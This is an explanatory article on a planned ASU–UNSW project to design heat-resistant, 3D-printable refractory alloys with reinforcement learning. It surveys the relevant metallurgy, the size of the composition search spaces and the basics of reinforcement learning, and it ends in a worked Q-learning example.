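# Reinforcement learning and 3D printing in the design of heat-resistant aerospace alloys

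## What the researchers announced in March 2026

Refractory alloys are based on metals with very high melting points, such as tungsten, molybdenum, niobium and tantalum. Engineers use them in parts that must stay strong under extreme heat, stress or radiation, for example in hypersonic aircraft. Most refractory alloys in service are decades old and were designed for casting and forging. They are poorly suited to metal 3D printing, in which a laser or electron beam builds a part by melting one thin layer of powder after another. Materials scientists have therefore begun to look for new alloys that stay strong at high temperatures and can also withstand printing, and some use machine learning in the search.

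In March 2026, Zhuang and Rielli (2026) described one such project in *AI and 3D printing help researchers create heat- and pressure-resistant materials*, an article for The Conversation, a news site on which academics write for the public. Houlong Zhuang is an associate professor of engineering at Arizona State University (ASU), and Vitor Rielli is a lecturer in materials science at UNSW Sydney in Australia. They plan to have a model propose alloys using reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, using scores for its attempts. They will then print the best proposals, test them, and feed the results back into the model. At the time of writing, they were still building the model and had not chosen any alloys.

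Zhuang and Rielli start from the problem that existing refractory metals are poorly suited to 3D printing. During printing, a laser melts the metal and lets it solidify thousands of times in quick succession, and temperature differences between nearby regions create large stresses inside the part. Several important refractory metals are brittle at room temperature and cannot absorb those stresses, so parts crack, warp or come out with internal defects. This is a problem for armed forces and aerospace firms, which would like to print replacement parts on demand, close to where they need them, and with far less waste than machining, which by the article's figure can waste up to 95% of the raw material. Zhuang and Rielli write that redesigning the alloys by traditional trial and error would take decades. They do not show how they arrive at that estimate, but it is plausible given how slow high-temperature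 testing is.

The program is to judge each candidate "virtually", before anyone makes it, on five criteria: strength above 1,000 °C, resistance to damage from oxygen at high heat, weight, cost, and whether a printer can produce it reliably. Zhuang and Rielli single out the last as crucial. The criteria conflict. Tungsten, for example, has the highest melting point of any metal, which helps with strength at high heat, but it is also about two and a half times as dense as steel, which adds weight, and brittle at room temperature, which makes it harder to print reliably. A program that learns from a single score has to trade the criteria off against each other, but the article gives no weights or minimum values for them.

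ASU does the computational design. UNSW prints the metals, tests them at high temperatures and studies their microstructure, the pattern of crystals and other internal features visible under a microscope.

Zhuang and Rielli acknowledge several obstacles. Experimental data on refractory alloys are limited, and suitable powders are expensive and hard to find. An alloy that does well as a thumbnail-sized sample may behave very differently as a large, complicated part. The program can reduce the number of experiments but cannot replace them, because every prediction still needs a physical test, which takes time and money.

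### The project's stage

Near the end of the article on UNSW's website, Zhuang and Rielli write, "We are currently building the AI model and assembling the experimental databases," and they expect to select the first candidates for printing and testing "later this year". The summary line above the article contradicts this by describing AI-designed alloys that "have been 3D-printed and tested in the lab." The article is more trustworthy because it is specific and comes from the people doing the work. An editor probably condensed the plan and made it sound already carried out, which is an easy mistake because the article also describes the planned system as if it were running ("The AI evaluates each candidate virtually").

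Other outlets carried the piece without the mistake. Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI, 3D Printing Help Researchers Create Heat- and Pressure-Resistant Materials* reprints the text but omits UNSW's summary line. Metalworking World Magazine's *Redesigning high-temperature alloys*, a rewrite for trade readers, reports that the model is still in development and that the first candidates are due by the end of the year. The only finished alloy in the article, NASA's GRX-810, was developed by other people.

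As of early December 2026, the team appears to have released nothing further on the project, whether a paper, a list of candidates or a test result. This is weak evidence about how the work is going, because laboratories often choose and print alloys months before they publish anything, and "later this year" still has a few weeks left. But it does mean there are no public results by which to judge the project.

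The collaboration predates the article. In February, ASU News' *ASU academics drive collaborative security, defense research across Indo-Pacific* (2026) listed it as "Intelligent Additive Manufacturing of Refractory Alloys via Reinforcement Learning" ("additive manufacturing" is the engineers' term for 3D printing), with Zhuang and Rielli as leads. It is funded by a seed grant from Security & Defence PLuS, a joint program of ASU, UNSW and King's College London. Security & Defence PLuS's *From Space to Semiconductors* (2025) announced that year's eight grants in June 2025, for work on security problems facing Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States and their allies. The grants cover fields well beyond metallurgy, including a study of public opinion on nuclear policy. The seed grant funds only early work, and Zhuang and Rielli write that they are talking to defense research agencies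 to prepare for larger programs.

### The two researchers

Zhuang comes to the project from computing. *When quantum computing meets alloy design* (Hilborn, 2023), published by ASU's engineering school, reported that he had won a $537,000 CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty, to develop quantum algorithms for finding new alloys. The funded project runs until the end of 2027. In *Quantum machine-learning phase prediction of high-entropy alloys*, Brown and Zhuang (2023) used quantum machine learning to predict which phases, or internal structures, an alloy of many elements will form. They did so because they worried that alloy datasets would grow exponentially and that ordinary computers would take prohibitively long to learn from them. Three years later, Zhuang counts too little data among the biggest hurdles. The two statements are compatible, since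 refractory alloys are a narrower class and high-temperature tests are harder to run, but the change suggests that this project's difficulty lies more in obtaining data than in processing it.

Rielli is an experimentalist. According to his UNSW profile, *Dr Vitor Vieira Rielli*, he finished his doctorate there in 2023 and has published mostly on nickel superalloys, the heat-resistant nickel-based metals used in jet engines. Several of his papers concern Alloy 718, a nickel superalloy used for engine disks. Others examine how repeated melting and later heat treatment change the internal structure of printed metals, including stainless steels and the superalloys IN718 and IN738. He also works with the atom probe, an instrument that removes atoms from a needle-shaped sample almost one by one and identifies them. His publication list runs into 2026 and includes no paper on a refractory alloy.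 His skills should carry over well enough, but refractory alloys will be new to him, and they fail in ways that nickel alloys do not.

So, on paper, the pair cover both halves of the plan. It is harder to tell how they will join the halves, because the article gives no algorithm, dataset, budget or list of elements for the program to choose from. It mentions tungsten, niobium and molybdenum only as examples of what refractory alloys contain. An article for the general public need not include such details, but without them an outsider cannot check whether the model is likely to work and has to judge from what other groups have achieved with similar methods.

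### The basic concepts

An alloy is a metal made by combining two or more elements, and its composition is the share of each element in it. Materials scientists usually give those shares in atomic percent, which counts atoms regardless of their weight. Atomic and weight percentages differ greatly for refractory metals. An alloy with equal numbers of tungsten and niobium atoms, for example, is about two-thirds tungsten by weight. In *From Quantum Annealing to Alloy Discovery*, Ibarra-Hoyos, Connors and colleagues (2025) made an alloy they write as Al8Cr38Fe50Mn2Ti2, using the usual notation in which each element's share follows its symbol. Of every hundred atoms, 50 are iron, 38 chromium, 8 aluminum, 2 manganese and 2 titanium. They measured its yield strength, the stress at which a metal begins to deform permanently, at 568 megapascals (MPa). They also compressed it by more than 40% without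 breaking it, which is a sign of good ductility, or how far a metal can deform before it breaks.

Refractory metals have very high melting points. Tungsten, for example, melts at about 3,400 °C, compared with about 1,450 °C for nickel. Strong bonds hold a refractory metal's atoms in a crystal structure that resists deforming even when very hot. Ordinary alloys soften with heat, and they also creep, which means they deform slowly and permanently under a constant load, even one they could carry for a minute without harm. For a part that has to hold its shape for hundreds of hours, creep can matter more than strength in a short test.

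Traditional alloys have one base metal with smaller additions, while high-entropy alloys have several main elements. Ibarra-Hoyos and colleagues define them as having four or more in nearly equal amounts. The entropy in the name measures how many ways the different atoms can be arranged on the crystal's sites. For an ideal random mixture it is −R Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ per mole, where xᵢ is the share of element i and R is the gas constant. An alloy with 90% of one metal and 10% of another has an entropy of 0.33 R, and one with five metals in equal parts has 1.61 R. High entropy makes the elements more likely to form a simple crystal in which they mix at random than compounds in which each has a fixed place. Such compounds are often brittle. People use the term "high-entropy" loosely. For example, the iron-chromium alloy above came out of a search for high-entropy alloys, although two elements make up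 88% of it.

A refractory high-entropy alloy has several main elements, most of them refractory metals. Zhuang and Rielli do not use the term, and their program might equally look for improved versions of alloys with a single base metal, but Zhuang's earlier work makes high-entropy candidates a fair guess. If so, the program will have many compositions to search. There are about 4.6 million ways to divide 100 atoms among five given elements, and other choices of elements would add more. Zhuang and Rielli speak of exploring thousands of recipes. Which ones they choose matters a good deal because, as Ibarra-Hoyos and colleagues point out, a small change in composition can push a property across an abrupt threshold.

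The most relevant form of metal 3D printing here is laser powder bed fusion, in which the machine spreads a thin layer of metal powder, a laser melts the areas that belong to the part, and the machine spreads the next layer on top. Each pass of the laser also reheats solidified metal underneath. An alloy has good printability if it can be printed this way without harmful cracks, pores or distortion. Printability is hard to score from composition alone because it also depends on the machine's settings. The same alloy can fail at one laser speed and print acceptably at another.

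In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts how it chooses so that it collects more reward over time. For alloys, an action might be to add five atomic percent of niobium to a partial recipe, with the reward arriving once the recipe is complete. In Zhuang and Rielli's account, the system rewards alloys that should perform well and discards those that fail. That description would also fit a program that scored random recipes and kept the best ones, but a reinforcement learning agent also learns a rule for which step to take from each point, so experience with one recipe guides how it builds another.

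The article compares the method to training a computer to play Go or chess, which is helpful up to a point. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself because the rules settle who has won, for free and without error. But to learn for certain how good an alloy composition is, somebody has to buy the powder, print a sample, heat it and pull it apart, so an agent can't practice this way thousands of times.

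The reinforcement learning program trains on a predictor instead of real experiments. The predictor is a fast model that estimates an alloy's property from its composition. Zhuang has built some of these predictors. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Neural Networks for High-Entropy Alloys Design*, Bandyopadhyay, Avlani and Zhuang (2024) trained neural networks on data from published experiments on 501 high-entropy alloys. The networks predicted each alloy's strength from its composition and processing, including annealing time, annealing temperature and the amount of cold rolling. On alloys held back from training, a standard network predicted yield strength with a root-mean-square error, which weights large errors heavily, of about 140 MPa. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network had an error of about 155 MPa with far fewer adjustable parameters. Annealing and cold rolling are steps for conventionally made metal,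 so a predictor for printed alloys would need different inputs and training data.

In the same paper, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also trained a network to predict which multi-metal carbides, a class of hard ceramics, form a single phase. It classified every compound in its test set correctly, but its predictions for new compounds matched 8 of 13 results in one set of laboratory experiments and 8 of 22 in another. The experiments may account for some of the disagreement, since the two sets had four compounds in common and gave different results for two of them. Even so, the finding is a reason for caution when using an agent with a predictor, because the agent is meant to find unfamiliar compositions with high scores, and a predictor's test score is least reliable for unfamiliar compositions.

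The last idea is therefore the closed loop, in which a model repeatedly proposes alloys, a laboratory tests them, and the results update the model. Zhuang and Rielli's plan has a much faster cycle inside a slow one. In the fast cycle, which runs on a computer, the agent proposes alloys and the predictor scores them thousands of times at almost no expense. The slow cycle uses powder, a printer and a furnace to make and test alloys, and it is the only one that produces new facts about metals.

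Other groups already use loops of this kind. Cafer Acemi, a doctoral student at Texas A&M University, won a journal award for a paper on one. Acemi told Texas A&M Engineering (2026) that "models guide what to make next" in the loop, while rapid experiments supply the evidence to refine those choices. At the University of Toronto, a team under Yu Zou has used AI-driven design to find 3D-printable alloys that keep their strength under extreme conditions, according to U of T Engineering's *Self-driving lab leverages AI to develop tough new 3D-printable metal alloys*. Zhuang and Rielli have not said how many alloys they will print in each round or how many rounds they can run.

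## What an alloy must withstand above 1,000 °C

Any new refractory alloy for engines has to compete with nickel superalloys, which engine makers have refined for decades. CMSX-4, one of the leading superalloys, begins to melt at about 1,340 °C, according to *Creep of single crystals of nickel based superalloys*. The gas in a modern jet engine can be hotter than that. Turbine blades survive because air cools them through internal channels and a coating insulates their surface, as Tsuru, Han and colleagues explain in *Intrinsic factors responsible for brittle versus ductile nature of refractory high-entropy alloys* (2024). Blades that could run hotter would need less cooling air, and the engine would waste less fuel.

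Zhuang and Rielli give no minimum values for their criteria, but a project at the US National Energy Technology Laboratory has set some for turbine blades. Gao, Alman and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Design of Cost-Effective Refractory High Entropy Alloys Strengthened by Precipitation*, require a yield strength above 400 MPa at 1,300 °C, less than 2% creep after 100 hours under 200 MPa, more than 1.5% elongation at room temperature and a density of at most 9 g/cm³. Coated samples must also keep their creep strength after 100 hours in air at 1,700 °C. Some of these targets look modest on their own (ordinary structural steel stretches by 20% or more before it breaks), but they are hard to meet together because the elements that help with one tend to hurt another.

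### Strength

A metal deforms permanently when defects called dislocations move through its crystals. A dislocation is the line between the part of an atomic layer that has slipped one position over the layer below and the part that has not. As the line moves, the slipped area grows. Only the atoms near the line change neighbors at any moment, so moving the line takes far less force than sliding the whole layer at once. Metallurgists strengthen metals by making dislocations harder to move.

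Tungsten, molybdenum, tantalum and niobium have a body-centered cubic crystal, with an atom at each corner of a cube and one in the middle. In the pure metals, strength depends on screw dislocations, which run parallel to the direction of slip and are hard to move. A screw dislocation advances when heat and stress push a short piece of it into the next position. The kinks at the two ends of that piece then move along the dislocation and bring the rest forward. Because heat supplies part of the push, these metals are very strong when cold and weaken quickly as they warm up. Edge dislocations, which run at right angles to the direction of slip, glide easily in a pure body-centered cubic metal and hardly affect its strength.

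Mixing atoms of different sizes changes this. An edge dislocation squeezes the crystal on one side and stretches it on the other. Small atoms fit better in the squeezed region and large ones in the stretched region, so the dislocation settles where the random mixture of atoms fits it well, and pulling it away takes extra force. A screw dislocation mainly shears the crystal without changing its volume, so atomic size matters less to it.

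Gao and colleagues calculate the effect with a theory by Francesco Maresca and William Curtin. For a given stiffness and atomic spacing, the strength at absolute zero is proportional to (Σ xᵢ ΔVᵢ²)^(2/3), where xᵢ is the share of element i and ΔVᵢ is the difference between its atomic volume and the alloy's average. The same sum raises the energy barrier that heat must overcome, so an alloy whose atoms differ more in size also weakens more slowly on heating. If the atoms come in only two sizes and a share x of them are small, the sum is x(1 − x) times the square of the volume difference. It is greatest when half the atoms are small. By this formula, a half-and-half mixture gains about three times as much strength as one with a 5% addition, which is a good reason to use several main elements.

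Zakia, Nahin and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Transition from Screw to Edge Dislocation Glide Enhances High-Temperature Strength*, tested the idea with vanadium, whose atoms have a radius about 8% smaller than those of niobium, tantalum and titanium. The team made an alloy of those three metals in equal parts and added 0, 8, 16 or 25 atomic percent vanadium. They kept the grain sizes similar and pulled samples in a vacuum at up to 1,300 °C. More vanadium made the alloy stronger, and with 25% its strength stayed nearly constant between about 300 and 900 °C. Neutron measurements at 900 °C pointed to screw dislocations in the alloy without vanadium and edge dislocations in the one with 25%. This fits with *Edge Dislocations Can Control Yield Strength in Refractory Body-Centered-Cubic High Entropy Alloys* (2020), which had reported that edge dislocations control the strength of the same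 alloy. But the change in dislocation type can't be the whole explanation, because it would only slow the loss of strength with heating, and the alloys with vanadium became slightly stronger near 500 °C.

At about 1,230 °C, all four alloys had roughly the same strength, so the vanadium no longer helped. At such temperatures atoms jump quickly from site to site, a process called diffusion, which allows dislocations to climb around obstacles. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *Nature publishes XJTU breakthrough with new ultra-high temperature ductile alloy* (2026) puts the onset of this softening at 0.5 to 0.6 of a metal's melting temperature, measured from absolute zero. Half the melting temperature is about 1,100 °C for niobium and 1,570 °C for tungsten, which is the main attraction of metals with high melting points. Because of this softening, an alloy's strength at 800 °C may be a poor guide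 to its strength at 1,300 °C.

NbTaTiV, the alloy with 25% vanadium, is one of the more promising refractory high-entropy alloys. In an earlier study by another group, it stretched by more than 40% at room temperature. Zakia, Nahin and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhanced Elevated-Temperature Strength in Refractory Complex Concentrated Alloys* that its tensile yield strength exceeds that of CMSX-4 above 1,000 °C. But these tests were short. The team held each sample at temperature for five minutes, then pulled it at a rate that reaches 2% strain in 40 seconds. A turbine blade carries its load for thousands of hours, and nobody has yet studied NbTaTiV's creep systematically.

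### Creep

A metal yields when the stress on it is high enough to set large numbers of dislocations moving at once. It creeps at much lower stresses, because diffusion keeps freeing dislocations that have become stuck. After an initial period, the creep rate usually settles to a minimum, which Zhang, Glatzel and colleagues describe in their 2026 review, *Creep behavior of high-entropy alloys*, by

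creep rate = A σⁿ exp(−Q/RT).

Here σ is the stress, T the absolute temperature, R the gas constant and A a material constant. Q is the energy barrier to the process that controls creep, often diffusion. The exponent n is between 4 and 6 when dislocations move by climbing. If n is 5, doubling the stress makes the metal creep 32 times as fast. If Q is 300 kilojoules per mole, heating the metal from 1,000 to 1,100 °C makes it creep about eight times as fast.

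The body-centered cubic crystal is a disadvantage here because its atoms are less tightly packed than those of a nickel alloy and diffuse faster. *Creep strength of refractory high-entropy alloy TiZrHfNbTa* (Gadelmeier, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reported the first tensile creep data for a refractory high-entropy alloy. TiZrHfNbTa melts at about 1,880 °C, more than 500 °C above the nickel superalloy CMSX-4, yet CMSX-4 was 25 times as strong in creep at 980 °C and 70 times as strong at 1,100 °C. TiZrHfNbTa also began to separate into different phases during the tests.

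CMSX-4 owes most, but not all, of its advantage over the refractory alloy to a dense array of tiny nickel-aluminum particles, which obstruct dislocations. When Gadelmeier and colleagues tested the superalloy's surrounding metal without the particles, it still had three times the creep strength of the refractory alloy at 980 °C. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that high-entropy alloys with a single phase often creep faster than existing commercial alloys, while some with strengthening particles look better.

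One of the better refractory alloys combines tantalum, molybdenum, titanium, chromium and aluminum. Ordered particles form inside its disordered crystal, much as they do in a superalloy. Yang, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Creep behavior of a precipitation-strengthened A2-B2 refractory high entropy alloy*, measured minimum creep rates comparable to those of CMSX-4 at 1,000 °C and above. They tested the alloy in compression, so the result does not show how long it would last under tension. Still, it suggests that creep resistance depends at least as much on fine particles as on a high melting point.

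### Ductility at room temperature

A part that works at 1,200 °C also needs some ductility at room temperature. Tsuru and colleagues list routine handling, accidental drops and thermal shock as reasons. A 3D-printed part must also survive the stresses of printing.

Body-centered cubic metals become brittle below a certain temperature because their dislocations need heat to move. Dislocations near the tip of a crack blunt it by moving, but when the metal is cold they move too slowly and the crack spreads. Tsuru and colleagues used compression tests to estimate this transition temperature at 354 °C for VNbMoTaW, which is therefore brittle at room temperature, and −26 °C for TiZrHfNbTa. Their calculations suggest that dislocations also form more easily in TiZrHfNbTa, which they attribute to its titanium, zirconium and hafnium.

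TiZrHfNbTa is the alloy that proved much less resistant to creep than CMSX-4. VNbMoTaW melts about 500 °C higher, so its atoms should diffuse more slowly and it may resist creep better, although Tsuru and colleagues stress that nobody had measured this. For these two alloys at least, the changes in composition that increase ductility also lower the melting point.

Compression tests can hide brittleness because compression presses small cracks shut, while tension pulls them open. A brittle metal may therefore carry a very large load in compression but almost none in tension. Kumar, Gou and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case in *Degradation of the mechanical properties of NbMoTaW refractory high-entropy alloy in tension*. At room temperature their alloy yielded at about 1,390 MPa in compression. In tension it broke below 70 MPa, with no measurable ductility at any temperature up to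 1,200 °C. A layer of metal oxide a few nanometers thick covered the boundaries between its crystals, and at 1,200 °C the cracks followed those boundaries.

Many of the high strengths published in the field were measured in compression. The usual example is MoNbTaVW, which retains a strength of more than 400 MPa at 1,600 °C in compression but has poor ductility in tension. If a database mixes compression and tension results without labeling them, a program that learns from it will overrate alloys like these.

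Fracture toughness, which measures resistance to the growth of an existing crack, is another weak point. Berkeley Lab (2024) reported that most alloys of this family have a toughness below 10 MPa√m, which makes them some of the most brittle metals on record. An alloy of niobium, tantalum, titanium and hafnium, Nb45Ta25Ti15Hf15, is more than 25 times as tough. *Self-adaptive dislocation morphing ductilizes a refractory high-entropy alloy* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related alloy that stays ductile from −269 to 1,400 °C. So brittleness isn't inevitable, but avoiding it can mean lower strength. At 900 °C, Nb45Ta25Ti15Hf15 has only about half the yield strength of NbTaTiV.

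### Oxidation

Refractory metals burn away or crumble in hot air well below their melting points. *Preparation of an MHC Alloy by Direct Doping of HfC* describes how molybdenum begins to oxidize at about 300 °C. At higher temperatures it forms molybdenum trioxide, which evaporates and leaves fresh metal exposed. Tungsten also forms a volatile trioxide, but it takes more heat to evaporate. Niobium's oxide stays on the surface but takes up more than two and a half times the volume of the metal it replaces, so it cracks and lets oxygen through. Some of the oxygen also dissolves in the niobium underneath and makes it brittle.

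Chromium, aluminum and silicon can protect an alloy because their oxides form dense layers that slow further attack, but each element has a drawback. Chromium's oxide tends to flake off above about 1,000 °C, and nitrogen from the air gets into the metal. Alloys rich in aluminum and chromium can resist oxidation up to 1,500 °C, but the aluminum makes the atoms take up fixed places in the crystal, which leaves the alloy with no ductility at room temperature. Large amounts of silicon form brittle compounds called silicides.

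Hinrichs, Winkens and colleagues (2025), in *A ductile chromium–molybdenum alloy resistant to high-temperature oxidation*, avoided part of this problem by using very little silicon. Their alloy is mostly chromium, with 36.1 atomic percent molybdenum and 3 atomic percent silicon, little enough for the silicon to stay dissolved in a single phase. They repeatedly heated and cooled samples in air for a total of 100 hours. At 800 °C, a version without silicon lost about 8 milligrams per square centimeter, while the one with silicon hardly changed weight. At 1,100 °C, the silicon-free samples fell apart, but those with silicon kept their shape.

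Silicon takes up oxygen just beneath the surface, which keeps the oxygen level there low enough for chromium to oxidize while most of the molybdenum does not. A layer rich in molybdenum then builds up under the chromium oxide and keeps nitrogen out, but the protection is incomplete at 1,100 °C, where Hinrichs and colleagues still saw slow evaporation. The alloy could deform at room temperature without falling apart, but they tested it only in compression, and some samples cracked.

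Alloys based on niobium and silicon present a smaller conflict of the same sort. In *Microstructural evolution and property variation* (2026), 2 atomic percent of tantalum gave the highest compressive strength at 1,250 °C, but the oxide layer that best kept oxygen out formed at 4 and 8 percent. A designer would have to choose between strength and oxidation resistance or rely on a coating, which protects the metal only while it stays intact.

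Hinrichs and colleagues also write that no simulation can yet accurately predict oxidation resistance or room-temperature ductility, and that the field still depends on unexpected discoveries. Zhuang and Rielli want their program to judge oxidation resistance before anyone makes the alloy, so this may be one of the hardest parts of their plan.

### Weight

Heavy alloys are a particular problem in spinning parts because the centrifugal load on a part rises in proportion to its density. A turbine blade made of a metal twice as dense needs twice the strength to spin at the same speed. Of the four main refractory metals, only niobium is about as light as a nickel superalloy.

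| Metal | Melting point (°C) | Density (g/cm³) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten | 3,420 | 19.3 | Brittle at room temperature and very heavy |
| Molybdenum | 2,620 | 10.2 | Its oxide evaporates in hot air |
| Tantalum | 3,020 | 16.6 | Heavy, and conventional alloys soften at extreme heat |
| Niobium | 2,480 | 8.6 | Its oxide does not protect it |
| CMSX-4 (nickel superalloy) | 1,340 (begins to melt) | 8.7 | Melts too early |

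Alloy designers can save weight with vanadium and titanium, but both melt below 2,000 °C. *Achieving synergistic strength-ductility in a novel refractory high-entropy alloy* (2025) describes one such alloy, made mostly of niobium, vanadium, titanium and tantalum, with 1% silicon. It has a density of 7.91 g/cm³ and stretches evenly by 15.7% in tension at room temperature. It was also stable, keeping more than 99% of its strength after 120 hours at 1,000 °C. But its yield strength drops from 958 MPa at room temperature to 258 MPa at 1,000 °C, already well short of the 400 MPa that Gao and colleagues want at 1,300 °C.

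### A tantalum alloy for 2,000 °C

In June 2026, a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China reported in *Nature* a tantalum alloy that is ductile at room temperature and strong at extreme heat. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which funded the work, gives the main figures in *Chinese Researchers Make Progress in Developing New Ultrahigh-Temperature Alloys* (2026). At room temperature, the alloy stretches by 35% before it breaks. Its tensile yield strength is about 200 MPa at 2,000 °C and about 100 MPa at 2,400 °C. At 2,400 °C, tantalum is at about 0.8 of its melting temperature, far beyond the point where most metals soften. Conventional tantalum alloys can carry 100 MPa only up to about 1,900 °C.

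The starting metal is tantalum with 12% tungsten and 1% rhenium by weight. Most of the improvement comes from a reaction between a small amount of added hafnium boride and the oxygen that tantalum always contains as an impurity. Hafnium binds oxygen very strongly, so the two form particles of hafnium oxide, which releases the boron. The boron reaches the boundaries between crystals faster than the oxygen does and prevents oxide from forming there. Some of the boron also gathers around the particles and stops them from growing. The particles therefore stay about 50 nanometers across and are spread evenly inside the crystals, where they can hold dislocations back even at temperatures at which other strengthening methods fail.

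The same oxide can make an alloy brittle if it forms inside the metal. Sahragard-Monfared, Belcher and Bajpai (2024), in *Tensile creep behavior of the Nb45Ta25Ti15Hf15 refractory high entropy alloy*, tested that alloy at 900 °C. It stretched a great deal before breaking in a vacuum, but in very pure argon, hafnium oxide formed along the boundaries between crystals and made it brittle.

A recent composite of tungsten, tantalum, vanadium and carbon appears to be much stronger than the tantalum alloy. *A two-step high-throughput design strategy* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has a yield strength of 625 MPa at 2,000 °C. But that is its strength in compression, and at room temperature it deformed by only about 4% in compression before breaking. After the experience with NbMoTaW, it would be unwise to assume that the composite could carry a similar load in tension.

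The tantalum alloy's ingredients imply a density of about 17 g/cm³, roughly twice that of CMSX-4, which nearly rules it out for turbine blades. It looks better suited to hot parts that do not spin, such as rocket nozzles. Tantalum also oxidizes quickly in hot air, so parts would probably need a coating. NSFC reports that the alloy resists creep better than earlier refractory alloys but gives no figures.

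Zhuang and Rielli conclude that composition alone does not determine an alloy's properties. The chromium-molybdenum-silicon alloy had a strength of about 1,100 MPa at room temperature as cast, but only 665 MPa after 48 hours at 1,600 °C had made its crystals much larger. 3D printing can also make a large difference. *Intrinsic edge dislocations promote high-temperature strength and ductility* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a niobium-based alloy printed by feeding powder into a laser's path. At 1,000 °C it had a tensile strength of about 497 MPa, 38% more than the same alloy after casting, because repeated heating and cooling during printing had filled it with edge dislocations.

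Printing can also add oxygen. In one study that Zhang and colleagues review, laser powder bed fusion raised the oxygen content of a chromium-cobalt-nickel alloy about fourfold, and much of that oxygen ended up in small oxide particles that seem to have slowed creep. In a refractory alloy, extra oxygen could instead collect at the boundaries between crystals and make the metal brittle. A predictor that uses only the composition would score both outcomes the same.

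## How a reinforcement learning agent searches for a composition

Even an agent that ignores processing and chooses only the composition can face a very large number of possible alloys. If a designer varies each element's share in equal steps, choosing a composition means dividing a fixed number of portions among the elements. With N elements and M portions, there are

(N + M − 1)! / [(N − 1)! M!]

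ways to do this, a formula that *Frequency estimate for multicomponent crystalline compounds* (2016) applies to alloys in general. Steps of 5% make 20 portions, so five elements give 24!/(4! 20!) = 10,626 compositions. The count includes recipes that leave out one or more of the elements. Only 3,876 of the 10,626 contain all five.

| Elements | Step | Compositions | Time to score them all at one millisecond each |
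|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10,626 | 11 seconds |
| 5 | 1% | 4,598,126 | 77 minutes |
| 9 | 1% | about 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 11 years |

A computer with a fast predictor can therefore score every composition in a five-element search, so a more sophisticated method is hardly needed. A learning agent becomes easier to justify with more elements, finer steps or a slower predictor. The "thousands of possible alloy recipes" that Zhuang and Rielli mention would cover a coarse five-element grid but only a tiny fraction of a nine-element one.

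Changing the composition in coarse steps saves time but can miss good alloys. The chromium-molybdenum alloy that Hinrichs and colleagues protected from oxidation contains 3% silicon, and a search in 5% steps would have missed it by going straight from 0% to 5%.

Designers usually narrow the set of possible compositions before they search it. Mulukutla, Khatamsaz and colleagues (2026), in *A BRAVE Alloy Design Campaign (Bayesian Risk-aware Alloy discovery and Exploration)*, looked for strong, ductile high-entropy alloys made from eight elements, mostly common ones such as iron and nickel. They counted 3,365,848 compositions when each element's share varied in steps of 4%. Upper limits on each element reduced the number to about 1.5 million. They then calculated which phases would be stable in each alloy and kept about 27,000 that should form a single phase, of which they made 48.

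Such filters can exclude the best candidates. In this family of alloys, vanadium adds strength but also promotes a brittle phase, so the strongest alloys had compositions very close to ones that failed. Mulukutla and colleagues conclude that a strict filter would have excluded that whole region. They used Bayesian optimization, which picks the next experiment from a model's predictions and their uncertainty. A strict filter would cause the same problem for a reinforcement learning agent.

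### Turning a recipe into a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning breaks the choice of a composition into smaller choices. The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes in detail. The state is the information the agent has when it chooses, which here is the current composition. An action changes the composition, for example by adding 10% niobium. A transition is the resulting move to a new state, for which the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. An episode runs from a starting state to an end state, such as a finished recipe.

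"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on the agent's earlier steps. This suits compositions well because adding niobium before tungsten gives the same recipe as adding it afterwards.

An agent can build a composition one element at a time or adjust a complete one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Inorganic Materials Design* (Pan, Karpovich and Olivetti, 2022), the agent designs inorganic compounds such as oxides. It starts with no elements and adds one, in a chosen amount, at each step, for at most five steps. In *AIMatDesign* (Yu, Bian and colleagues, 2025), the agent designs metallic glasses, which are alloys whose atoms have no regular crystal arrangement. It starts with a complete composition and adds and subtracts elements. An episode lasts up to 128 steps and ends early if the agent finds a composition that meets all the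 targets.

The second approach has an advantage for alloys because the agent can receive a meaningful reward after every step. If it starts from a complete composition, every legal step leads to another complete composition. A recipe with 40% niobium and the rest undecided is not yet an alloy, so a predictor can't sensibly score it.

The agent tries to maximize its return, which is the sum of the current and future rewards:

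G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 on the sixteenth step counts as about 0.86 when γ is 0.99. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

A discount factor (γ) below 1 makes sense for a robot that should finish quickly, but the number of steps a program takes to choose a composition does not affect the resulting alloy. In an alloy search, a strong discount could favor compositions that happen to be a few steps from the start. If every episode has the same short length, the programmer can set γ to 1. If each reward is also the rise in the alloy's predicted score, the rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so passing through a poor alloy on the way to a good one does not reduce the agent's total reward.

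The sequence is artificial, since the elements all end up in the same melt. Dhaliwal (2026), in the conference abstract *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Alloy Design for Energy Materials*, still suggests that people can look at which elements the agent picks over many episodes, which should make its proposals easier to explain. The abstract gives no example, and a pattern in these choices would show what the agent has learned about the predictor, which may not be true of the metal.

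### Learning from each step

To choose well, the agent has to estimate how much reward an action will eventually lead to. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, does this with a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. It estimates the return if the agent takes that action and then makes the best available choice at every later step. After each transition, the program updates the estimate:

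new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available in that state. The learning rate α sets how much each update changes the estimate.

Suppose an action has an old value of 0.40 and earns a reward of 0.2. The best next action has a value of 0.6, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. The reward plus the discounted future value is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.74, which is 0.34 more than the old value. The program adds a tenth of that difference to the old value, so the new value is 0.434.

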